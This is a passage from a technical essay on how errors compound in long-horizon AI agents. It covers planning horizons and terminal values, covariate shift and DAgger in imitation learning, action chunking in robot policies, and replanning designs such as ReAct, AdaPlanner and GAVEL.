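Later work relaxes the second condition, with mixed results. *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (2021) finds that forecast errors add to the regret, but that their effect shrinks exponentially the further ahead the forecast is, which suggests that a long horizon does little harm. In the simulations of *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025), however, a horizon of 10 steps was too short, 20 was best when the predictions were inaccurate, and regret tended to rise as the horizon grew from 30 to 100 steps. The paper attributes this to longer plans also amplifying the errors in their predicted costs.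 So the best horizon seems to depend on how good the model is.

For AI agents, the last condition is probably the most important. If every mistake does harm immediately, a planner that looks only a short way ahead notices it, but many real mistakes look like progress for a long time.

### The value of the place where the plan ends

A hiker in fog wants to descend from a ridge to a valley 1,000 m below. A path descends 50 m per stage and reaches the valley after 20 stages. A gully descends 100 m per stage, but after four stages it ends above a cliff, and the hiker can't climb back up. The hiker has a perfect map, always knows their position, and plans to lose as much height as possible over the next $H$ stages.

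With $H = 4$, the gully offers 400 m and the path only 200 m, so the hiker takes the gully. They check their position and replan after every stage, and each time the new plan is to continue down. After four stages they are stuck. None of the checks reveals an error, because the hiker is always exactly where they planned to be.

With $H = 5$ the plan includes the stage at which the hiker is stuck above the cliff, but the hiker still chooses the gully because it gives 400 m against 250 m for the path. The path beats the gully only from $H = 9$, where it gives 450 m. A longer horizon can also make the outcome worse. If the gully starts with one flat stage, a hiker with $H = 1$ chooses the path and gets to the valley, while a hiker with $H = 3$ chooses the gully, which gives 200 m against 150 m for the path, and ends up above the cliff. The 2009 lecture notes point to a similar example in Bertsekas's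 textbook, in which a longer horizon makes a controller perform worse.

The hiker goes wrong for lack of a $V$. If $V$ were the number of stages from each point to the valley, and infinite where no route exists, the hiker would choose correctly with $H = 1$. Similarly, a planner for the pole with $V(x) = 1.774x^2$, the true cost of all future steps from a tilt of $x$, finds the best correction by looking one step ahead. But calculating the 1.774 requires accounting for all of those future steps.

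A planner can get a usable $V$ in several ways:

- **Restrict where plans may end.** The hiker could accept only plans that end at a point with a known route to the valley. Lin and colleagues use a strict form of this for one of their results, by requiring every plan to end at the target. It is safe, but it rules out good plans that end somewhere the planner can't vouch for.
- **Simulate a simple rule to the end of the task.** This is called rollout. The planner tries each possible next action, simulates a crude rule from there on, and picks the action with the best final result. According to *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control*, rollout always does at least as well as the crude rule alone. Suppose the crude rule for the pole is the timid $u = -0.2x$. Starting from a tilt of 1, it costs 5.47 in total. Rollout on top of it costs 1.92, and the best possible is 1.77.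 *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains such jumps by showing that, for this kind of problem, rollout amounts to one step of Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations that closes in on the answer very quickly.
- **Estimate it from features of the state.** Chess programs can score a position by the pieces left and how freely they can move. Developers set the weights by hand or let a program learn them from experience.

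$V$ only needs to be accurate about how much better one stopping point is than another, because adding the same constant to every state's value doesn't change which plan is chosen. But those differences must be accurate even for states where much of the task may remain. With rollout, the simulator must instead accurately predict what happens after the plan ends.

The argument for replanning has a serious gap. Replanning does turn a long task into many short planning problems, but each of them requires a judgement about the rest of the task. That judgement is sometimes easy, as when a navigator prefers to be closer to the port, but in other cases it is most of the difficulty. A software agent can test whether today's change works, but no test measures how much harder that change will make next month's work. This may partly explain why agents in ChainSWE fixed fewer bugs when they had to build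 on their own earlier changes.

### Tasks that succeed or fail

A pole's tilt is a number that can shrink by half. Most tasks for AI agents aren't like that, since the agent either has a false belief about the database or it doesn't. A model with three states captures the same idea. A run is clean if nothing is wrong, contaminated if it contains an error that could still sink it, and failed if it is beyond rescue. At each step:

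- a clean run becomes contaminated with chance $e$ (the error rate);
- a contaminated run fails with chance $f$, becomes clean again with chance $r$, and otherwise stays contaminated;
- a failed run stays failed.

For $e = 0.03$ and $f = 0.05$, the table gives the hazard rate that a run settles into and the number of steps after which half of all runs have failed.

| Recovery per step ($r$) | Long-run hazard | Steps until half have failed |
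|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 0.0088 | 85 |
| 0.25 | 0.0046 | 153 |
| 0.5 | 0.0026 | 268 |
| 0.9 | 0.0015 | 453 |

Raising $r$ from 0 to 0.5 makes the hazard more than 11 times smaller, although the agent makes errors exactly as often as before. When $r$ is well above $e$, the hazard is roughly

$$\frac{e\,f}{e + f + r}$$

which is the share of time that a run spends contaminated, multiplied by the chance of failing while it is. Recovery works by shortening the time in which an error can do damage. An agent that fixes only one error in ten at each step still repairs two thirds of them eventually, because it gets about seven tries on average before the error is either fixed or fatal.

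Feedback keeps the pole within $2w$ indefinitely because the gusts are bounded and no single one can knock it over. In the three-state model, an error can be fatal on the next step, before the agent can fix it, so the chance of failure still adds up over time. With any positive hazard, a long enough run will fail. Even if the agent repaired every error that hadn't already proved fatal, the hazard would stay at about $e \times f = 0.0015$. To get below that, the agent has to make fewer errors or work so that errors take longer to cause failure, for example by testing changes on a copy before touching the original.

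Replanning counts as recovery in this model only if it makes the run clean again. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the typical replan changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the trouble, so the run stayed contaminated. (They looked only at failures, so this gives no estimate of $r$.)

The model is also relevant to Zhao's finding that the hazard may rise within a task. A run that starts without errors can't fail on its first step. Without recovery, the hazard is about 0.01 at step 10 and 0.024 at step 50, and it approaches 0.03. In the model, the hazard rises only because errors take time to cause failure, not because the agent gets worse at its work.

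## Covariate shift: why agents trained on good examples fail once off course

The three-state model takes the recovery rate $r$ as given, and the ship's navigator knows how to steer for the port from any position. An agent that learned from examples may not know how to get back on course. It tends to respond well in situations that resemble its examples, and good examples contain few mistakes to recover from.

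Imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, developers record the situations an expert met and the expert's action in each, then train a model to predict the action from the situation. The trained model is a policy, a rule that picks an action for any situation.

### A van that always drove in the middle of the road

Dean Pomerleau, then at Carnegie Mellon University, ran into the problem when he trained a small neural network to steer a converted van from camera images. The first version, described in *ALVINN* (1989), learned from 1,200 simulated road images and then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau wanted the next version to learn by watching a human drive, but warned that it would need to see how to get back to the middle of the road after a mistake as well as examples of accurate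 driving.

A good driver never demonstrates how to steer back to the middle of the road, because they are already there. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau generated the missing examples with software. It shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van stood up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off. It then calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver was heading for. After about five minutes of this training, the network could drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour.

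Covariate shift is the gap between the situations an agent trained on and those its own actions lead it into. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues credit Pomerleau with first observing it in imitation learning and note that it keeps recurring in work on self-driving cars. It is often worst when the policy can see its own previous actions. Such a policy may predict a recorded expert's actions very well but do far worse when it has control. One plausible reason is that a driver's last steering angle predicts the next one well, so the policy learns to repeat the previous action and, once in control, repeats its own errors. Language-model agents nearly always see their own earlier actions, so a model that acts worse after reading its own mistakes may be showing the same kind of shift.

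Pomerleau's method needed a task with simple geometry, where he could calculate both what the camera would have seen from the wrong position and the right response. Nobody can do this with a recording of a programmer at work, because it would mean calculating what the codebase would look like after a bad decision three hours earlier and how best to repair it.

### Where the square comes from

Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert on a share $e$ of steps, measured in the situations the expert reaches, and that each wrong step costs 1. Over $T$ steps, it seems that the policy should make about $eT$ mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can instead be as high as

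$$e\,T^2$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the policy can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can affect. After a mistake, the policy is in a situation the expert never reached, and $e$ does not measure how it behaves there. In the worst case, it gets every remaining step wrong.

With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the bound is 1,000 wrong steps out of 1,000. A policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time on the expert's path can reach this bound. Since $e$ is an average over the steps, all the error can fall on the first one. The policy then always gets step 1 wrong and leaves the expert's path, so it can get the other 999 steps wrong too, even though it would have gotten them right on that path.

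Most policies would spread their errors more evenly. If the policy slips with chance 0.001 at each step and never recovers, it makes about 368 wrong steps on average. On a task of 100 steps it would make about 5, so a task ten times longer produces about 75 times as many wrong steps. (A pure square would give 100 times as many, but the count cannot exceed the length of the task.)

Recovery by luck does not help much. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula by Kääriäinen for a model that predicts each item of a sequence from the one before:

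$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e} + \frac12$$

The formula applies to a sequence of yes-or-no values in which a wrong value makes the next one wrong too, unless the model makes another mistake that cancels the error. A model that gets one prediction in 1,000 wrong when it is always given the correct previous value gets about 284 wrong when it makes 1,000 predictions in a row from its own output.

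| After a slip, for $e = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$ | Expected wrong steps |
|---|---|
| The agent is back on course at the next step | 1 |
| The agent needs ten steps to get back | about 10 |
| The agent gets back only if a later slip cancels the first | 284 |
| The agent never gets back, slips spread evenly | 368 |
| The agent never gets back, all slips at step 1 | 1,000 |

The error rate on the expert's path is the same in every row, so a test on recorded expert data would give all five agents the same score.

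### DAgger: let the learner drive and the expert comment

The remedies Ross and Bagnell proposed in 2010 were awkward. One trained a separate policy for every time step, which is impractical for a long task. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which is simpler and keeps a single policy.

1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
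2. The learner does the task itself, and the developers record every situation it reaches.
3. The expert states, for each of these situations, what they would have done there. The learner has already acted, so the expert's answers change nothing in that run.
4. The developers add the new pairs of situation and answer to all the earlier data and train the policy again on everything.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and at the end keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

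The new examples are on-policy data, meaning they come from situations the agent itself reaches. If the agent drifts towards the edge of the road, the next round of training includes that situation and how the expert would steer back.

To see why the cost is now linear in $T$, let the learner act for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest, and call the total cost $J_t$. Then $J_0$ is the expert's cost and $J_T$ is the learner's. Going from $J_{t-1}$ to $J_t$ changes only who decides at step $t$. If the learner makes the same choice as the expert there, nothing changes. If it makes a different one, the cost rises by at most some amount $u$, because the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $e$ as the learner's average rate of disagreement in the situations it reaches itself, adding up the $T$ changes gives

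$$J_T \le J_0 + u\,e\,T$$

A task is recoverable when $u$ is small, meaning that after any single wrong action, an expert who took over could get back to normal within a few steps. The size of $u$ depends on the task and the expert. For $e = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the extra cost is at most 1 if $u = 1$, and at most 10 if $u = 10$. But if one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is $eT^2$ again. On-policy data can't teach an agent to recover from a mistake that no expert could recover from.

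The two values of $e$ are also not quite comparable. In the first bound, $e$ is the error rate on states the expert visits, while in the second it is the error rate on states the learner visits. Some of the learner's states are very unusual, and it may be harder to train a single policy that copies the expert in all of them.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A human expert provided the steering. A policy trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. With one lap of data per round, the DAgger policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. A policy trained with an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

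In Super Mario Bros., the policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the training data never included Mario standing right next to an obstacle. The policy received accurate, timely feedback, with a new view of the game five times a second. Even fifty views a second would not have helped, because observing a state helps only an agent that has learned what to do in it. This resembles the software agent that reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex Turner, though nobody has shown that the causes are the same.

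The gains were smaller in handwriting recognition, where the policy read a word letter by letter and used its guess for each letter as a hint for the next. Training with correct hints gave 83.6% accuracy per letter, and DAgger gave 85.5%. A wrong hint matters little because the policy can still see the next letter, so there was not much covariate shift to fix.

### When plain copying is enough

For more than a decade, the usual reading of this work was that long tasks need interaction with an expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is partly a product of how the old analysis measured error. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which trains the policy to give high probability to each action the expert took. Language models train on the same loss when they learn to predict text. For an expert who always acts the same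 way in the same situation, the learner falls short of the expert by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies the learner chooses from, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task does not appear. Take a task that either succeeds or fails ($R = 1$), a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$. Then 1,400 demonstrations are enough to come within 10 percentage points of the expert's success rate, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

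The proof treats each run as a whole. Until the learner first departs from what the expert would do, both face the same situations. The probability that the learner ever departs is therefore the same whether measured on the learner's runs or the expert's, and covariate shift does not increase it. The learner can lose at most $R$ times this probability.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound. The chance of ever departing is at most $eT$, and the new analysis shows that the logarithmic loss reduces this whole-run chance in proportion to $1/n$. Longer demonstrations give the same network more examples to learn from, so $e$ falls roughly as $1/(nT)$. Substituting this into $eT^2$ gives something proportional to $T/n$, which is linear in $T$. The result doesn't help an agent that already has $e = 0.001$ on a 1,000-step task, because its $eT$ is 1. It needs $e$ to be far below 0.001, and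 the theorem gives the number of demonstrations required.

The result needs three conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. If even the best candidate makes some errors, those errors can cost a factor of $T$ more again, depending on how one measures them.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural networks do. With a separate rule for each step, the penalty returns, and DAgger can do better than plain copying.
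- The expert must be deterministic. When the expert's choices are partly random and every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$, and no interactive method avoids this in general.

When the conditions hold, Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method beats plain copying in every case, even on recoverable tasks. Their experiments agree with the theory where the conditions hold by design. They gave the imitator the same network architecture as the expert, and in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap to the expert did not grow with the length of the task. The gap did grow in their language task of closing a string of open brackets in the right order, where the expert's policy had to become more complex as the strings got longer.

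The first condition seems doubtful for AI agents that learn from people. A programmer knows things about the project that the recorded text leaves out, so the model can't copy the decisions that depended on them. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task that shows what interaction adds in such cases. The expert's first move is so intricate that copying it takes a huge number of demonstrations, but the second move can easily correct a wrong first move. DAgger learns the correction from a few runs, while a learner that has only recordings must keep trying to copy the first move. They call the example somewhat contrived, but in many real tasks it is also easier to learn to fix a mistake than to learn never to make it.

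### Steering wheels are harder than keyboards

The argument about the first departure fails for continuous actions, such as moving a robot arm or turning a steering wheel. A model can pick the same word as the expert, but it will never turn the wheel by exactly the same angle. It therefore departs slightly from the expert at step 1 of every run, and the outcome depends on whether these small differences grow.

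Errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems, where the effect of a push dies away by itself. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies such systems with an expert who keeps them stable. If the learned policy is smooth and either deterministic or has the same random noise added everywhere, then for some of these systems its error when it runs is exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than its error on the expert's data. This holds for any method that learns only from the expert's recordings.

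A variant of the pole equation shows how a policy's own feedback can make a stable system unstable. In $x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t) + u(t)$, any error halves at each step if the policy does nothing. A policy that has learned the wrong reaction, $u = 0.6x$, changes the equation to $x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t)$, so errors grow as they do for a pole that nobody corrects.

In the proof, the learner faces one of two possible systems, each with its own expert, and cannot tell from the demonstrations which one it is. Either expert's policy would destabilise the other's system. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate the expert. Any smooth policy that imitates well on the expert's path therefore destabilises one of the two systems. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands, or random ones, led to larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

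Exponential compounding can sometimes be avoided. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the lower bound for stable systems does not cover more complex policies, such as those that commit to short runs of actions between observations (action chunks). Plain copying also works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. But when the system may be unstable, as a balanced pole is, and the learner has only the expert's recordings and no knowledge of how the system behaves, no policy or training method can prevent exponential compounding in the worst case, so the data has to change.

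That change can take less work than DAgger. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, add random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations, so the recordings show how the expert corrects small errors. They prove that this prevents exponential compounding without the learner ever acting during training, provided that the expert can recover from small disturbances. They treat this kind of stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability. In a simulated running task, the noise did about as well as more elaborate methods with repeated rounds, and in a harder humanoid task it was more reliable than DAgger. Pomerleau's shifted images also added situations near the expert's path to the training data.

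### Language models that train on their own runs

Language models choose from a fixed list of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the results for continuous actions do not apply to them directly. Fine-tuning a model on recordings of good work is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, and Foster and colleagues' conditions determine how well it can work. Developers of AI agents also train the model on its own output, mainly in two ways.

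On-policy distillation is close to DAgger with a model as the expert. A weaker model, the student, writes text or carries out a task. A stronger model, the teacher, processes the same text and computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student is therefore trained on the situations it reaches itself, including those after its own mistakes, and a run of 10,000 tokens yields 10,000 training targets without any human work. The main weakness is that the teacher may be bad at recovering from the student's mistakes. The bound $u\,e\,T$ assumes an expert that can recover, but a teacher that rarely makes those mistakes may have had little practice repairing them, so its predictions could be worst where the student needs them most.

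Reinforcement learning on the model's own runs needs no expert. The model attempts a task many times, a test or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The model again trains on situations it reached itself. But the score often comes only at the end, so a run of 1,000 steps may produce one score, while DAgger would produce 1,000 labels. The model also has to get back on course by itself at least occasionally before training can reinforce how it did so.

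Foster and colleagues consider, in theory, an expert who says how much worse each possible action is than the best one, instead of only naming the best one. This feedback can improve learning by an arbitrarily large amount, but only for a learner that interacts. In their example, adding the same information to recordings of the expert doesn't help. A verifier that scores intermediate steps of the model's own runs gives a rough version of this feedback, as long as the scores are right.

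As a model improves, training on its own runs also gives it fewer chances to learn recovery. At $e = 0.001$, about 63% of 1,000-step runs contain at least one slip. At $e = 0.00001$, only 1% do. Developers who want a model that is both accurate and good at recovery probably have to deliberately start some runs from damaged states, such as a codebase that already contains a wrong change.

### The price of on-policy data

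According to Spencer and colleagues, the trouble with interactive methods is that they must query a demonstrator repeatedly. In the Mario experiment, each method collected 5,000 data points per round for 20 rounds, or 100,000 in total. That was possible because the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. A human expert who needed 30 seconds per answer would spend more than eight hours labelling one run of 1,000 steps, and much longer if each answer required reading through what the agent had done so far. With a limited number of runs per round, DAgger's theoretical guarantee requires a number of rounds that grows with $u^2T^2$, although 15 to 20 rounds were enough in the games.

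The other drawback of DAgger is that a partly trained policy has to act. This is harmless in a game that puts a fallen kart back on the track, but it can be dangerous in a real van. Letting the expert make some of the decisions in the early rounds limits the damage and gives more varied data. In the Mario game, halving the expert's share each round gave a slightly better result than handing over completely after the first (an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980), probably because the expert got Mario unstuck and the learner then saw more of the level. Adding noise to the demonstrations is safer still, since the expert stays in control throughout.

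None of these measures is enough when a single wrong action does lasting harm, such as sending a wrong payment or deleting a database. Developers then need a simulator or a copy of the system where the agent can make mistakes, and what it learns there about recovery is useful only to the extent that the simulator or copy behaves like the real system.

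## When to replan and when to keep to the plan

Replanning never worsens the expected outcome for a planner that has the right probabilities and always finds the best plan. Robots trained to copy people meet neither condition, and they often do better when they replan from new observations less often. Language-model agents face the same choice, but each new plan also requires another call to the model.

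### Why robots commit to short runs of actions

A policy that uses action chunking predicts the next $k$ actions from one observation, carries out some or all of them without looking again, and then predicts the next chunk. Nearly every large robot-learning project since 2023 has used action chunking, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026). On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated robot-arm tasks, a policy that chose each action from the current camera view succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, while one that used chunks succeeded in 89.2%.

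Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to stability. A robot's policy often outputs a target position for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the joints until the hand gets there. Because that controller corrects continuously, the effect of one slightly wrong command can fade even if the policy receives no new observations. But a learned policy may react wrongly to small deviations, and replanning at every step repeats the wrong reaction each time.

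In the stable system from the discussion of imitation learning, a policy that reacted wrongly at every step made errors grow by 10% per step. If the policy instead plans four actions at once and gets only the first one wrong, the error grows by 10% once and then halves three times, leaving about 14% of the original error at the end of the chunk.

The guarantee of Zhang and colleagues requires chunks of at least

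$$k \ge \frac{\ln C}{\ln(1/\rho)}$$

steps, where $\rho$ is the factor by which the system itself shrinks an error per step, and $C$ depends on how strongly the system and the policy respond to small changes. For the same $C$, a system with $\rho = 0.9$ needs chunks about 6.6 times as long as one with $\rho = 0.5$. In an unstable system, such as the balanced pole, chunks only give errors time to grow.

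Lazzati and colleagues doubt that commitment is what helps. They tested delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as a one-step policy and never commits to anything. These are the success rates for some of their tasks:

| Tasks | Current view, one action | Chunks | Delayed | Random delay |
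|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero, delayed policies did about as well as or better than chunks. One reason is that human demonstrators sometimes pause. In one drawer-opening task, the demonstrator reached the handle, held still for several steps, perhaps to check the grip, and then pulled. A policy that sees only the current view can't tell the first step of the pause from the last, so it predicts a mixture of waiting and pulling. A slightly older view shows the arm still approaching, so the policy can tell how long the arm has been at the handle. Across Libero-90, the view from ten steps earlier was the best predictor of the demonstrator's action.

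Pauses explain only part of the gain from chunks. Across tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much the demonstrator's behaviour depended on the past and how much chunks helped. They also attribute the gain to old observations containing less of the policy's accumulated error, which makes them look more like the training data. They prove that a one-step policy's loss can grow as fast as $2^H$ over a task of $H$ steps, while with either chunks or delays of $k$ steps it grows at most as fast as $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For $k = 10$, this limits average growth to about 27% per step, compared with up to 100% for the one-step policy.

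This differs from the pole example, where acting on old measurements made a good correction unstable. The rule for the pole was right at every tilt, so the newest measurement was always the best one to act on. A copied policy, however, is least reliable in the situations its latest errors have created.

The result for delayed policies doesn't hold on Tool Hang, a task that requires precise insertion, where the best delayed policy was 23.6 percentage points behind the chunked policy. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the gap to an effect like averaging over several models. A chunked policy learns to predict each action from the current view, from the view one step before, and so on, and the errors in these predictions are partly different. When the robot instead acted at each step on an observation of randomly chosen age, it closed most of the gap, again without committing to a chunk.

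### What happens to one small error

Zhang and colleagues assume that an uncorrected error in the state of the robot and the objects it handles shrinks at a fixed rate, while the bounds of Lazzati and colleagues require only that it not grow from one step to the next. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested this kind of assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks from three benchmarks.

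The test starts from a state in the middle of a task and adds a small random error to the first action, about as large as the errors the trained policy typically makes. In the open-loop condition, the simulator replays the remaining actions unchanged. In the closed-loop condition, the policy replans at every step. Because the policy is partly random, the runs with and without the error use the same random draws, so that any gap between them comes from the injected error. Goyal measured this gap over the next 24 steps, repeated the test eight times per state, and fitted a growth rate. A state counts as unstable if the fitted gap at least doubles over the 24 steps and as stable if it at least halves, provided the direction is statistically clear. All other states count as unresolved.

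The table shows the open-loop results for states taken from the demonstrations. The remaining states were unresolved.

| Task | States tested | Error shrank, 24 steps | Error grew, 24 steps | Error grew, first 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 2,485 | 0.0% | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| Can | 9,254 | 2.9% | 15.1% | 60.6% |
| Square | 12,723 | 1.5% | 27.9% | 62.4% |
| Tool hang | 45,633 | 1.4% | 31.3% | 65.6% |
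| Coffee | 332,981 | 5.5% | 18.4% | 42.0% |
| Nut assembly | 33,251 | 4.7% | 20.2% | 40.1% |
| Square, generated demonstrations | 12,874 | 1.6% | 29.8% | 63.7% |
| Stack | 8,445 | 0.3% | 18.0% | 74.5% |
| Open cabinet | 33,238 | 1.2% | 3.2% | 74.4% |
| Open drawer | 24,226 | 2.5% | 4.3% | 77.3% |
| Counter to cabinet | 23,724 | 0.1% | 5.9% | 84.7% |
| Turn on tap | 19,968 | 1.0% | 6.7% | 84.5% |

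In every task, clear growth was more common than clear shrinkage, though most states showed neither over 24 steps. Median growth over 16 steps ranged from 13% to 50% across tasks. When Goyal lowered the threshold for growth from a factor of 2 to 1.5, the unstable share for tool hang rose from 31.3% to 46.6%. The figures were similar in most tasks for states that the policy reached by itself, so the physics seems to be much the same off the expert's path.

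The gap grows mostly in the first few steps and then levels off, which is why the values in the last column are so much higher than those in the one before it. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee allows an error to grow at first as long as it fades later, but within 24 steps it rarely faded. A chunk that ends after a few steps may therefore stop while the error is still growing, whereas a longer chunk spreads the same early growth over more steps. Goyal doesn't claim that repeated short chunks add up to more error, because each test injected only one error.

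Goyal ran the closed-loop test on ten of the twelve tasks because the other two had no trained policy. In each task, replanning clearly shrank the error in only 3 to 88 states and did not in hundreds of others. Hardly any of the states where an error grew in open loop became stable when the policy replanned. More often they became unresolved, and some stayed unstable. Replanning therefore often stopped an error from growing but rarely got rid of it.

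The stability account requires the system to absorb errors by itself, and the replanning argument requires the policies to correct them. Both rarely happen in the robot data, so neither account fits. These policies learned from demonstrations with no added errors, and Goyal recommends training them on disturbed states and the actions that recover from them. The study covers only simulated tasks and measures what happens to an error, not whether the robot finishes its task, so its results don't establish which chunk length is best.

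### Three designs on one task

Software agents don't have joints that drift, and a blocked command usually fails with a message. The design question is when to let the model reconsider its plan. *AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text-only household simulation, where the task is to put some clean lettuce on the dining table. The first plan is to search the likely places for lettuce, clean it at the sink, and put it on the table. This plan mistakenly leaves out picking up the lettuce and walking to the sink.

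A plan-then-execute agent needs only one model call, but it would follow this plan to the end and fail. After finding the lettuce, it would try to clean it from wherever it was standing, which would have no effect. Then it would go to the dining table and try to put down a lettuce it wasn't holding.

A step-by-step agent calls the model before every action. In the best-known version, *ReAct* (2022), the model writes a short thought, chooses one action and then gets the result. On the lettuce task, after finding the lettuce, it would write that it should next take it to a sink, and then do so. The thoughts matter. In one run in the paper, an agent that acted one step at a time but wrote no thoughts was given a similar task, putting a clean knife on a countertop. It picked up the knife, walked to another countertop and tried to clean the knife in the sink from there. The simulator returned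 a message that nothing had happened. The agent never recovered and kept repeating the same commands, although it received a new observation after each one. Papers still commonly compare against ReAct's format, for example *Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026).

AdaPlanner writes the whole plan as a program, with a test after each part of what should be true by then. On the lettuce task, the third part ends with a test that the lettuce is clean. The test fails, so the program stops and reports the agent's location, what it is holding (nothing) and its last three interactions. The model then rewrites the plan so that the agent takes the lettuce, checks that it is holding it, walks to the sink and cleans it. The agent resumes at the third part, without searching the house again.

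Sun and colleagues compared the methods on 134 ALFWorld tasks, with a limit of 50 actions. With GPT-3, AdaPlanner succeeded on 91.8% of tasks and ReAct on 61.9%. AdaPlanner averaged 15.6 actions per task and ReAct 25.8. ReAct calls the model for every action, so it also made roughly 26 calls per task. The number of calls AdaPlanner makes doesn't depend on how many cupboards the agent opens. On the lettuce task it would need about six calls: one to write the plan, one to check its syntax, one to rank the places to search, two to read the lettuce's label from the simulator's text (before and after the revision), and one to revise the plan.

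Most of AdaPlanner's lead seems to come from the precision of code, which probably makes both the plan and its tests clearer, so revision may not be the main reason for it. With GPT-3.5, AdaPlanner succeeded on 81% of tasks when it wrote plans as code, but on only 46% when it wrote them in ordinary language. ReAct scored 47.8% with the same model.

### Repairing a plan without asking the model

When a plan fails, the error often implies the correction, so calling the model again uses unnecessary compute. For example, if a robot can't grasp a cup because the cup is too far away, it should walk to the cup. *GAVEL* applies this idea to simulated household tasks that take about 12 actions each. It keeps a graph of the objects, where they are, and what each of nine basic actions requires and changes. Before the robot moves, a checker simulates the plan on this graph. If an action's requirements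 don't hold, it inserts the missing steps, such as walking to a cupboard and opening it. The system calls the language model again only for problems it can't solve with the graph.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: success | Calls | Seconds | Qwen3-8B: success | Calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan once | 21.8% | 1.0 | 9.2 | 41.2% | 1.0 | 13.3 |
| Replan on reported failures | 55.4% | 3.4 | 27.6 | 76.4% | 2.7 | 24.6 |
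| Graph repair only | 67.7% | 1.0 | 9.2 | 76.2% | 1.0 | 13.5 |
| Graph repair, then replan | 88.8% | 1.7 | 15.0 | 91.8% | 1.5 | 15.5 |

With the larger model, graph repair matched replanning using one call instead of 2.7. With the smaller model, it did better than replanning and took a third of the time. The two methods fix different errors, so combining them works best. A planner that worked only from differences between the current graph and the goal graph, with no language model proposing the steps, completed 60.2% of 500 longer instructions. It failed on every instruction that required an appliance, because the graph did not show, for example, that washing a plate means running the dishwasher.

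Plans from stronger models still need repair. On 100 instructions that each combined several tasks, GAVEL raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 24.6% to 99.2% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 38.6% to 99.4%. With these models, checking and repair added at most 0.2 seconds of planning time.

In the single-task experiment, GAVEL carries out its final plan without revising it. This works because the graph predicts the results of actions almost perfectly, and on all 100 single tasks a detailed physics simulator matched the simple one on which plans succeed. An agent with such an accurate model gains little from observing what its actions do. A software agent in an unfamiliar codebase has no such model, and GAVEL's checks don't cover whether a real arm could reach a cup.

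### Step-by-step agents can be greedy

An agent that reconsiders at every step may still judge each step only by how good it looks now. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* models step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy. In state $s$, the agent takes the action with the highest score $\hat{u}(s,a)$, and that score need not reflect what happens later:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a} \hat{u}(s, a)$$

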